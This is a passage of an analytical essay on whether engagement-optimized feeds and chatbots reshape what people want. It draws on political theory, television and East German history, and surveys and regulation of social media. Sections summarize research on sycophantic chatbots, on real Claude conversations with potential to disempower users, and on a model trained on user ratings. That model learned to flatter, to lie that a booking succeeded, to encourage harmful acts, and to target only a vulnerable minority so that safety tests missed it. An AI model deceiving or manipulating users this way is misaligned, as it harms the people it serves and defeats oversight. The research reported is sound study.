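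Those experiments measured people straight after a single exchange. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. The researchers assigned some of them to have 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot.

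People normally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family. Users of the sycophantic chatbot had a weaker preference than users of the neutral one, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, and found the chatbot nearly as attractive a source of advice as the people closest to them. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent just as much time with other people.

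This looks like the soup example on a small scale. Being understood by a friend takes some explaining, and people who had just been understood without having to explain seemed to find the friend a little less satisfying. Both effects are small. The change in advice-seeking appeared early and then held steady, and the study doesn't show what happened after the three weeks.

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, without labels, and choose one to keep talking to. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

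These results suggest that many people prefer, trust and intend to return to a chatbot that flatters them, even when it gives no better advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people were less satisfied with an AI with an "objective" manner than with an ordinary one (3.76 against 4.41) and trusted it less (3.73 against 4.26). The ordinary AI scored about as well as two versions that the researchers had made sycophantic. On these figures, a company would lose satisfaction and trust by making its chatbot sterner than users are used to, but would gain little by making it more flattering. If ordinary chatbots are already as sycophantic as Cheng's tests indicate, the loss from removing flattery matters more than the gain from adding it.

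### Training on thumbs-up ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns when its users' ratings are its reward. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been safety-trained. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers repeatedly adjusted the model toward replies that earned a thumbs up and away from the others.

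They built four settings in which a bad reply could earn a good rating.

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them |
| Booking a trip | Hearing nothing about a booking error that they couldn't see | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk them out of the trip |
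| Advice on a risky action | The conversation after they had taken the action and enjoyed it | To play down the risks so that more of them took it |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, although the model initially showed almost none of it in most settings. It also appeared in larger models.

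Only some of this involves changing the user. In the therapy and political settings, each conversation was a single exchange, and the model did best by indulging a want the user already had. The advice and booking settings had two exchanges, so a reply could affect a later rating. There the model learned to push undecided users toward a risky act that would put them in a good mood, and to make travellers doubt a trip it had failed to book. Carroll's earlier example of Bob, who comes to value conspiracy content after the system shows it to him, works the same way. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten exchanges and found no significant increase in harm, which they attributed to unstable training.

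Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. The researchers therefore reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users doing so, and described those users in the model's instructions as gullible or overly dependent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and to give everyone else appropriate advice. This still happened when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. Because most conversations were normal, the model scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

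Mixing ordinary safety data into each round of training, up to 75% of the total, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about the booking and became more likely to steer the user away from making one, which is harder to spot.

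No real person took part in the experiment, so it can't show that users' beliefs, wants or attachments would change. As in the simulations of feeds, the researchers built in the weaknesses that the model exploited. The experiment does show that training can find such weaknesses even when only a small minority of users have them, and that the other users would give little warning because they would see nothing wrong. Williams and colleagues point out that a separate study with human raters found a milder version of the effect, in which training on people's feedback led models to mislead them about factual and coding answers.

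### Patterns in 1.5 million real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar problems in actual use. The Anthropic-led study covered 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Claude models classified the conversations so that the researchers could work from summaries.

They looked for conversations that might lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. They call this disempowerment potential, because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the user. Where the potential was at least moderate, they also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

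| Type of harm | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0.076% of conversations (about 1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Value judgements handed over to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None found |
| Actions handed over to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

At the top rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for false beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the harms, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software. In a typical case of possible value distortion, the chatbot called the user's partner toxic or narcissistic and told the user to leave. Users nearly always asked for these judgments and seldom objected to them.

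In a set of more than 500,000 chatbot conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. But when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had written and regretting it, the ratings were well below average. People seem to have objected when they noticed the harm, and those with a new false belief usually hadn't noticed. Rating is voluntary, so users who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

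Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which turns human ratings into a training signal. They wrote 360 prompts meant to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the ones the preference model scored highest. These were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random, so the model neither encouraged nor discouraged the harmful behaviour, whereas the simulated users in Williams's experiment encouraged it.

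The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Users may have become more willing to confide in the chatbot, or a different group of people may have started giving ratings.

Because the study looked at single conversations, it can't show whether anyone's values changed over time. It found no completed case of distorted value judgement in the main sample, but its method could detect one only if the user recognized the distortion and said so in the same conversation. A person who had fully adopted the chatbot's values would have no reason to say so. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero use mathematical models to explore how assistants and users might influence each other over longer periods, but there is little evidence yet to check such models against. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de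 Arruda and Moreno (2026) note that most studies of people handing decisions to AI record what people say they do or would do, instead of observing their decisions. They found almost no systematic research on how repeatedly handing decisions to AI affects people's ability to think a question through for themselves.

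## How changed preferences could weaken objections

To correct a proxy, people have to notice a harm, judge it bad, say so, join with others and force a change. A shift in what people want could interrupt any of these steps, but so could other things. Suppose a video app that starts the next clip automatically keeps a town's teenagers up until one in the morning.

| Step | A changed preference that would interrupt it | A failure with preferences unchanged |
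|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | Parents have lost their taste for long texts and never open the school's report on sleep | Only the company knows how late the children watch |
| Judge it bad | Parents who now love late-night clips think a tired morning is a fair price | Parents blame the tiredness on homework |
| Say so | A father minds, but now cares more about seeming relaxed to his online friends | He minds, but fears that other parents will mock him |
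| Join with others | A mother who used to go to meetings now prefers an evening alone with her phone | Parents announce a meeting on the app, which shows the post to hardly anyone |
| Force a change | Voters want the app more than the rule, and vote out the councillor who proposed it | The council has no authority over a foreign company |

Everything in the last column can happen to people who know exactly what they want. For example, Facebook users who saw no reshared posts knew less about the news, and in Christiano's story, complexity and competition prevent the last step.

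A changed preference is worse, because contented parents have no motive to repair the other steps. Wanting the app more isn't enough to make them content, though, since many participants in the smartphone experiment thought they used their phones too much. Objections will fade only if people's judgement of the app also changes, or becomes too weak for anyone to give up an evening to act on it.

### Settling for what is on offer

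People's judgements can change simply because they see no alternative. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He calls this adaptive preference formation, meaning that people adjust their wants to fit what they believe they can get. Elster was criticising utilitarianism, the view that arrangements should be judged by how well they satisfy people's wants. On that view, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes because he thinks they are sour, even though he thinks so only because he can't have them.

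Adjusting to circumstances is often wise, and Elster exempts people who do it knowingly, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might. The fox changes his mind without realizing it. He also tends to overshoot, disparaging the grapes more than he needs to. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, finds Elster's distinction unclear because many harmless wants, such as hunger, also form unconsciously. He suggests that a preference is suspect when the person can't be aware of its true explanation. If the fox recognized why he thought the grapes were sour, he could hardly go on thinking it.

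In the town, a mother may see no way to take her daughter off the app because the whole class uses it, and may come to feel that late nights never hurt anyone. The difficulty of leaving the app would be enough to change her mind, even if the app never showed her anything.

Elster doubts that the powerful can produce such resignation. Rulers may benefit when their subjects give up, but that doesn't show that the rulers caused it. Explaining resignation by its benefits requires a feedback mechanism through which those benefits sustain it. He also thinks rulers can't easily instil resignation on purpose, because it is a state of mind that can't be produced by aiming at it.

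Both objections could fail for a system trained on engagement. If resigned users watch more, training will favour whatever makes users resigned, even if nobody intends it. The simulations by Krueger and by Kasirzadeh and Evans show feedback of this kind, but neither included resignation, so the mechanism remains possible but undemonstrated.

### Power over what people want

The political theorist Steven Lukes, whose example Elster was attacking, thinks that power often works by shaping what people want. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974, expanded in 2005), he distinguishes three dimensions of power. Robert Dahl and other political scientists of the 1960s studied the first by looking at open disputes and counting who won. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the second, control of the agenda, which officials and elites use to keep grievances from becoming issues. They noted that a demand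 can be blocked before anyone voices it, before it reaches the people who decide, or while officials are carrying out the decision.

Lukes's third dimension of power covers cases where people have no grievance. He argues that the most effective use of power is "to prevent such conflict from arising in the first place". People may accept their position because they can't imagine another, or because it seems natural or good. He cites Martha Nussbaum's account of a woman who did heavy labour at an Indian brick kiln and thought it normal that women there could neither earn promotion nor learn the skills open to men. Lukes also insists that power can shape desires through institutions and habits without anyone intending it, so his account covers companies and recommender systems even when no one plans to make people docile.

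Contentment and successful manipulation look the same from outside. Bachrach and Baratz thought that an observer can't tell whether a consensus is genuine when everyone acquiesces, and suggested leaving the question to philosophers. Lukes replies that a claim about someone's real interests must rest on evidence that could have proved it wrong.

One of his examples, from Amartya Sen, includes such evidence. In 1944, the year after the Great Bengal Famine, 48.5% of widowers in a health survey said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, although women were significantly worse off in health and nutrition. Because there was evidence of the women's condition besides their own reports, an observer could see that their low rate of complaint didn't reflect good health. Someone studying the video app could similarly compare what teenagers say about their sleep with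 how long they sleep.

John Gaventa tested the third dimension in the Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining area of Kentucky and Tennessee. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), he asked why people there mostly put up with poverty, black lung and malnutrition while a British company and its absentee owners controlled the land and its coal. He argued that, over generations, the use of power had kept some issues and voices out of politics and, in its extreme form, had led people to accept and even defend an unjust order. This acceptance was never complete, and the region also saw violent union struggles.

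In a 2018 conference paper on the valley, Gaventa partly accepted the political scientist James Scott's criticism that a researcher who looks for quiet may overlook hidden resistance. Two large community organizations had grown in the area over the previous forty years. Both began as small groups in places that mining companies tightly controlled, and went on to fight destructive mining and unequal taxation across their states. Over the same period the valley's politics moved the other way, and in 2016 about 80% of voters in its four counties chose Donald Trump. Gaventa concluded that quiet and resistance coexisted, and that local anger at corporate control somehow did not carry over into national politics.

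Decades of domination by one owner did not destroy people's ability to object. Many of their efforts failed later, between organizing locally and forcing a change. Gaventa and Schwartzman show in *Power and Just Transitions* that as coal declined, new forms of power emerged in the valley while old ones remained.

### Losing the comparison

Objections can also disappear without anyone changing their mind. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described the "shifting baseline syndrome", in which each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its own career as normal and measures losses from there, even though stocks have already shrunk. If stocks fall by 30% in each of four generations, 76% of the fish are lost, but the last generation measures a loss of only 30%.

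Pauly's remedy was to treat old anecdotes as data. He mentions a colleague's grandfather who set mackerel nets between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in them. Few people working there decades later would have thought to miss the tuna.

For recommender systems, the equivalent is a child whose first feed already ranks posts by predicted engagement. Unlike Elster's fox, which stopped wanting the grapes, the child never wanted a different feed. As people who remember something different are replaced by people who don't, the average attitude changes even though each person's stays the same. A trial that follows adults can't detect this, however long it runs. The change would also be hard to undo by persuasion, since there is no earlier preference to bring back. But feeds are easier to compare than fish stocks, because anyone can still open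 a chronological feed or a newspaper archive if they think to look.

### Objections in hiding

Scott's criticism of Gaventa comes from *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), which argues that subordinates mostly comply without consenting. Scott separates the public transcript, meaning what subordinates say and do in front of the powerful, from the hidden transcript of jokes, songs, folktales and secret worship. He draws on evidence from slavery, serfdom, untouchability and similar systems, and argues that people in those societies could readily imagine a world without their masters. Slave and peasant uprisings were frequent and almost always failed, which suggests that the rebels were too hopeful, whereas under Lukes's theory one would expect them to be resigned.

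Lukes answers that Scott's evidence comes from the places most likely to support him. Scott writes that coercion "virtually inoculates" people against complying willingly, because someone who obeys out of fear needs no other reason. Where power is gentler and inequality harder to see, willing acceptance should be more common. Lukes adds that the same person can both pretend and believe. Scott allows some exceptions, such as people who expect to rise from a low position, or inmates of prisons and camps where nobody can talk freely.

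Engagement-driven apps coerce almost no one, so by Scott's reasoning their users are more likely than serfs to accept the arrangement sincerely. Users also have less reason to hide complaints, so their silence is better evidence of contentment than a serf's. A video maker whose income depends on an app's ranking is an exception, and may well keep quiet about any complaints.

People also discover each other's hidden objections by talking. Someone who takes a grievance to a chatbot may feel understood, but others with the same grievance don't learn that they share it. Evidence from Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that personal problems might move to chatbots. If grievances about work or politics did too, people might object as much as before but find it harder to join with others.

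In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran explains how hidden objections can suddenly become public. People may misrepresent what they want because of social pressure, which he calls preference falsification. Each person has a threshold, the amount of public opposition they need to see before joining it.

Suppose ten neighbours all dislike the video app. One will complain regardless of what the others do. Two will complain once two others have, and the remaining seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others respectively. At first, only one neighbour complains. If one of the two who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one, that neighbour complains too. Two complaints are enough to bring in a third person, three bring in a fourth, and so on until all ten are complaining, although nobody's opinion of the app has changed. Kuran used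 this kind of reasoning to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

By the same arithmetic, a preference shift could silence people whose own preferences had not changed. If the app wins over only the newly brave neighbour, the first one is alone again, and the other eight say nothing although they still object. A shift in a few people who would have spoken early can do as much damage as a shift in most of the population. It is also easier to reverse, because the chain would restart if one other person became willing to speak early.

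Kuran thinks that hidden objections can weaken over time. People who conceal their opinions also conceal their reasons, so the reasons drop out of public discussion. Younger people may then never hear the objections, which is another way Pauly's problem can arise.

### When the pressure lifts

These accounts are hard to tell apart while no one is objecting, but they imply different outcomes once the pressure lifts, for instance because a rival service opens or a court orders a change.

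| Account | Why people are quiet | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Elster | They have stopped wanting what they can't get | The want returns once the option is within reach |
| Lukes | They have learned to see the arrangement as good or natural | Quiet continues, and objections grow slowly with new information and organizers |
| Pauly | They have never known anything better | Quiet continues until records or outsiders supply a comparison |
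| Scott | They object in private and comply out of prudence | Open defiance comes soon, in words people already use among themselves |
| Kuran | Each person waits for others to speak | Little may happen at first, then a large protest that surprises even those who join it |

Existing trials give only hints. People wanted Facebook less after a month away from it, which is fairly close to Elster's case. The political views of X's long-term users hardly changed when they left the ranking algorithm, as one would expect if shaping lasts. But these results concern app use and political views, not support for restricting an app. A direct test of the accounts would give people a good alternative to an app and a private vote on restricting it, then measure how many changed their minds and how soon.

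### Italy's entertainment television

Whole societies have gone through something like this, and researchers have measured how long the effects last. In the early 1980s the Italian businessman Silvio Berlusconi built a commercial television network, Mediaset, by buying local stations. About half of Italians could receive it with a good signal by 1985, and nearly everyone could by the end of 1990. Until 1991 it had no news programmes and mostly showed soap operas, action series, cartoons, sport and light entertainment.

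*The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2019) compared voting in places that could receive the channels before 1985 with voting in similar places that got them later. Hills and valleys made reception vary between neighbouring towns, much as if by chance. Working within small areas, the researchers compared each town's signal with the one it would have had without obstacles. Before Berlusconi entered politics, towns with stronger reception had voted much like the others.

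In the 2017 working paper, a signal one standard deviation stronger raised the 1994 vote for Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, by 0.85 percentage points. The effect stayed between 0.7 and 1.0 points in all five elections from 1994 to 2008, then disappeared in 2013. The towns served early had only about three more years of Mediaset on average, yet the effect was still visible more than two decades later.

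The effect varied widely by age. People who were under 10 in 1985 became 7.8 percentage points more likely to vote for Forza Italia, and people aged 55 or over became 9.8 points more likely. The researchers found no significant effect on people in between. The likely reason for the effect on the older group is loyalty to the channels. They were 17 points more likely to watch Mediaset's news once it began, and that news favoured Berlusconi.

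People exposed to the entertainment as children scored about 0.25 standard deviations lower in numeracy as adults and about 0.2 lower in literacy. They were also 13 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics and 10 percentage points less likely to belong to a voluntary association, party or union. Interest in politics helps people notice harms, and associations help them join with others, so entertainment seems to have weakened two of the steps of correction. But weaker reading and arithmetic are losses of ability, and only the loss of interest in politics is clearly a change in what people want.

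Mediaset also gained some protection from reform. The Italian left had long criticized its dominance and wanted to reform the media industry, and fear that the left would win was one reason Berlusconi ran. Durante and colleagues estimate that without entertainment television, his coalition would have won 18 fewer of the 463 seats that the two main coalitions contested in 1994. This assumes that the votes his party gained came from its main rivals.

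Much of the evidence from Mediaset, Berlusconi's television company, also applies to feeds and chatbots. Mediaset didn't choose its soap operas to win votes, since Berlusconi decided to enter politics only in the early 1990s. The effect on voting was largest among heavy viewers. For children it appeared years later, so a trial of adults lasting a few weeks would miss it. Comparing places that got the channels earlier and later probably understates the total effect, because almost everyone had them by 1990. But Mediaset broadcast the same shows to millions of people, while a personalized feed might push different people in different directions and barely change election results.

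The changed preferences also didn't tie voters to one party. In 2013, when the effect on Forza Italia vanished, the towns with early reception gave about half a percentage point more of their vote to the Five Star Movement, a new party led by a former comedian and harshly critical of political elites. The researchers think viewers had kept a taste for plain language and media personalities, which led them to vote against the establishment.

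### East Germans after reunification

For more than forty years, communist East Germany tried much harder than any television network to shape what people wanted. After reunification in 1990, East and West Germans lived under the same system again, so economists could track how the difference in their preferences changed.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)*, used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked who should be responsible for people's financial security. East Germans were more likely than West Germans to choose the state, especially older East Germans, who had lived under communism longer. The gap was narrowing, and the economists estimated that it would close in one to two generations (about 20 to 40 years). Part of it may have reflected higher unemployment in the East rather than ideology. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *The Effects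 of Communism on Popular Preferences*, gives the other explanation, that decades of state intervention and indoctrination taught people to see the state as essential to their well-being.

The 2017 wave of the same survey shows that this forecast was too optimistic. In 1997, East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely than comparable West Germans to favour the state, depending on whether the question was about the unemployed, the sick, families, the old or people needing care. These gaps shrank by about 4 to 6 points over the next five years, but only the gap on unemployment narrowed significantly further in the fifteen years after that. The gap on care for the sick fell by just 1.5 points between 2002 and 2017, to 9.8 points, and at that rate it would take another 98 years to close.

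Individuals the survey followed throughout had nearly stopped converging, so most of the later narrowing came from younger people replacing older ones. Some of the difference passed to people who never lived under communism. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with an East German parent were more likely to want the state to support families and old people, whether they were born in the East or the West. The sample had fewer than 900 people, and the differences on the other three questions were too small to be sure of.

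This reversion is much slower than the fading of smartphone habits, and it shows that a preference can outlast the system that produced it by decades. But East Germans still objected to that system, and their mass protests in 1989 helped bring down the regime. When asked later, about a fifth of those who had grown up in the East, excluding former party members and others close to the regime, said they had taken part in the demonstrations or opposition movements of 1989 and 1990. Even these opponents kept a preference that the regime had encouraged. On four of the five questions in 1997, they wanted a larger role for the state than West Germans did.

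Users of an AI system that changed their tastes could likewise want more of what it taught them to want and still vote to restrict the company behind it. The East German state ran the schools and the press and punished dissent, which no app does, so the persistence of its influence is probably closer to an upper limit for AI than a forecast. But East Germans resented much of that control and knew that another Germany existed next door, and many could watch Western television. People who have chosen a chatbot, and like it, may be slower to look for a comparison.

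## Whether objections to engagement-driven platforms have faded

Facebook launched its news feed in 2006, and for much of the time since, engagement has influenced what most internet users see. If living with such systems wears down people's objections to them, some sign of that should be visible by now. This is only a partial test because no comparable society stayed off the platforms, so objections could be strong today and still be weaker than they would otherwise have been. A feed also has less scope to change people than a chatbot they talk with every evening.

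### Using an app and wishing it away

Some people use an app every day but would be glad if it disappeared. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured how common this is among US college students who used TikTok or Instagram in the summer of 2023. The researchers told participants they would pay some students to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and designed the offers so that nobody could gain by answering dishonestly.

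The researchers first asked users how much money they would want for leaving while everyone else stayed. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked users to assume that the other participating students at their university had also received an offer to leave, and the averages fell to $39 and $37. Finally, users chose between everyone staying and every participating student leaving, themselves included. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 to have everyone leave, and Instagram users would pay $6.

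The first and last answers seem to conflict, but they compare different things. Let $u(1,X)$ be the value a student gets from using TikTok when a share $X$ of the campus uses it, and $u(0,X)$ the value of going without it. Economists usually assume that $u(0,X)$ is zero, so that people who don't use a product are unaffected by how many others do. Bursztyn and colleagues assume only that $u(0,0)$ is zero, meaning a campus without TikTok. The first answer then measures $u(1,X) - u(0,X)$, and the last measures $u(1,X)$ alone:

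$$u(0,X) = u(1,X) - [u(1,X) - u(0,X)] = -24 - 55 = -79$$

On average, being the one student without TikTok is $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody has it. The second answer covers the remaining case, where a student is one of the few who still have the app.

| Average value to a TikTok user over four weeks | Other students use it | Other students don't |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps TikTok | −$24 | +$39 |
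| The user leaves TikTok | −$79 | $0 |

Whatever the others do, a student with these values is better off keeping the app. When all of them keep it, each is $24 worse off than if none had it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. The students use the app daily by choice while sincerely wishing it would go away.

Users varied widely around these averages. About 60% of TikTok users would pay to have everyone, themselves included, leave for a month, but only 46% of Instagram users would, and the median Instagram user would want about $10 to accept it. A shared month off is also different from abolishing an app, and when the researchers asked about abolition directly, only 33% of TikTok users preferred a world without TikTok, while 57% of Instagram users preferred a world without Instagram.

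The sample probably leaned toward critics, because only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Among Instagram users who refused, 39% still said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The mass deactivation never happened because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to sign up. The Instagram participants put the chance of that at 45% on average. To check whether students simply dislike technology companies, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps. Users would want money to give those up even if everyone else did too.

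Among users who preferred a world without the app, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, given by 76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction. Many of these students, then, notice a harm and judge it bad, but lack a way to act together. *Product market traps in social media*, a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), adds that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people who stay away, for example with features that divide account holders from everyone else. Such a company profits without changing what anyone wants.

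Heavy use also seems to affect the two kinds of valuation differently. Daily users wanted more money than less frequent users to leave while others stayed, by $23 for TikTok and $14 for Instagram. The differences were smaller and too imprecise to rely on when everyone would leave. In this small sample, heavy users were more attached to their own accounts but not clearly happier that the app existed.

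### Teenagers who grew up with ranked feeds

The idea of shifting baselines implies that objections should be weakest among people who have never known anything but engagement-driven platforms. American teenagers are a reasonable test of this. *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health* (Faverio, Anderson and Park, 2025) compares surveys from 2022 and autumn 2024.

| Share of US teens aged 13 to 17 who say that | 2022 | 2024 |
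|---|---|---|
| Social media is mostly negative for people their age | 32% | 48% |
| Social media is mostly positive for people their age | 24% | 11% |
| Social media is mostly negative for them personally | 9% | 14% |
| They spend too much time on it | 36% | 45% |

All four answers became more critical within two years, among people who were small children when ranked feeds took over. If growing up with a feed made it seem natural and good, we would expect their answers to become less critical.

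But teenagers worry much more about their peers than about themselves. *New data*, from the newsletter technosapiens, offers two explanations for the rise. The platforms may have become worse, which teenagers would notice in their friends, or teenagers may be repeating the increasingly negative messages they hear about social media. An opinion picked up this way can still support a new law, but it would last only as long as parents, schools and newspapers kept repeating it.

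A later survey is more favourable to the platforms. Faverio, Park and Gottfried (2026), in *Teens’ Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat*, asked 1,458 teenagers about each app separately in autumn 2025. About seven in ten users of each app called their experience mostly positive and 3% called it mostly negative. Between 63% and 71% thought they spent about the right amount of time on it. Roughly four in ten TikTok users said it hurt their sleep, so some of them must have noticed a harm and accepted it. A preference shift that weakens objections could produce these results, but so could ordinary enjoyment, and a single survey can't distinguish the two.

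Among teenage TikTok users, 28% said they spent too much time on the app, while 44% of parents said this of their own child. Parents have long worried about how their children spend their time, so the gap may have little to do with remembering life before feeds. If memory does explain part of it, adults who grew up with the apps will gradually replace the strongest objectors.

### Using AI more while trusting it less

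People similarly both use and criticize AI. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly".

People hold these views even as they use AI more. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of US adults who use chatbots has risen substantially since summer 2024, and about one in four now use them daily. Yet most adults think AI is advancing too quickly, and younger adults are also deeply sceptical. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the same gap between use and opinion in March, with Generation Z the most pessimistic about jobs.

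So people haven't become generally content with AI as it has become more familiar. But much of their worry is about jobs and human control, and someone can hold it while being delighted with their own chatbot, so the polls are weaker evidence about objections to what chatbots optimize. The polls also hint at a problem with acting on objections, since 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well.

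### What nobody has measured

The ideal study would record what people think of a type of service before they first use it, then track over several years whether they want it changed or restricted, and compare them with a group that started later. No published study seems to have done this for ranked feeds or chatbots. The Pew surveys sample different teenagers each time, all of whom live among people who use the apps. The experiment that paid people to leave Facebook measured a fall in their demand for it, which is different from support for restricting it.

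Even a perfect trial of individuals would miss some effects of widespread social media use. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) points out that widespread use can create pressure on companies to remove harmful content and demand for tools such as time-limit apps and phone lockboxes. A trial would have to take a large part of a country's population off social media to detect such effects. Because of such effects, objections may grow with exposure for a while as more people see the harm.

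Australia may come closest to such a trial. Its online safety regulator, eSafety, is following more than 4,000 children and family members for two years, beginning just before a national age limit took effect. The evaluation also asks what children and parents think of the restrictions, according to Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids*. But it has no comparison group without the law, and most children have kept using the apps.

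### What laws and verdicts have changed in the apps

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from having accounts, with a maximum penalty of A$109.2 million. Platforms removed access to about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*.

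The effect on use has been much smaller. For *Early days, early insights* (2026), eSafety surveyed children shortly before the law took effect and again three months later. The share of 10-to-15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026), but the share who had used such a platform in the past four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Children can browse without logging in or borrow a relative's profile. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reports that half of those who still had an account said no platform had asked them to confirm their age, and that platforms sometimes let children repeat the same age check until they passed.

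The companies have therefore added age checks and made it easier to report underage users. The law governs who may hold an account, not how feeds are ranked, so a 17-year-old sees the same kind of feed as before. A second law might reach further. On 25 November 2026 Australia's parliament passed a Digital Duty of Care, which makes technology companies responsible for preventing online harm, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Australia Makes Technology Companies Responsible for Preventing Online Harm* (2026). It is too recent to have changed any product.

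The European Union has regulated platform design directly. Since 2023, its Digital Services Act has required very large platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In 2024, TikTok agreed to withdraw from the EU a scheme that gave people points for watching videos. These measures changed the products, although people still see the personalized feed unless they switch it off.

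In 2026 the European Commission moved on to the platforms' central features. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll could put people into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). TikTok, which could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's worldwide turnover, called the findings false and meritless. In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of infinite scroll and autoplay on Instagram and Facebook (Hutchinson, 2026, *EU Commission preliminarily finds Meta apps addictive*). In November it preliminarily found that TikTok's recommender system breaks the law by creating a "rabbit hole effect" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Preliminary findings don't compel a company to change anything, because it can first contest them. Dittmer (2026),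 in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, argues that real reform will take binding rules, since platforms may otherwise settle for quick fixes.

In the United States, objections have mostly gone through the courts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she became addicted to their services as a child, and it awarded $6 million. A verdict in New Mexico had come a day earlier, and a campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) called it historic. A judge refused in June to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and the companies appealed in July (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). Meta takes in more than $6 million in under an hour, so the award matters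 mainly as a guide to what thousands of similar suits could cost. It did not require either company to redesign its service.

Objections to engagement-driven platforms have become strong enough to produce laws, investigations and verdicts within about a year. Most changes so far affect who can open an account or which features users can switch off, and few affect what the ranking systems optimize.

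### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Changing the proxy can also go wrong. In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He presented this as a correction and said he expected it to reduce the time people spent on the site. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal published in 2021, another motive was to reverse a decline in comments and other activity.

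Under the new scoring, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. Comments were supposed to show that people were having conversations, but as with replies on X, people also comment when they are angry.

Facebook's own researchers warned that the new ranking was having unhealthy side effects on politics and news, and that publishers and parties were moving toward outrage. European parties told the company much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Some parties that had shifted this way said they worried about the long-term effect on democracy. The parties had an interest in blaming Facebook for their own tone, so their account doesn't prove what caused it.

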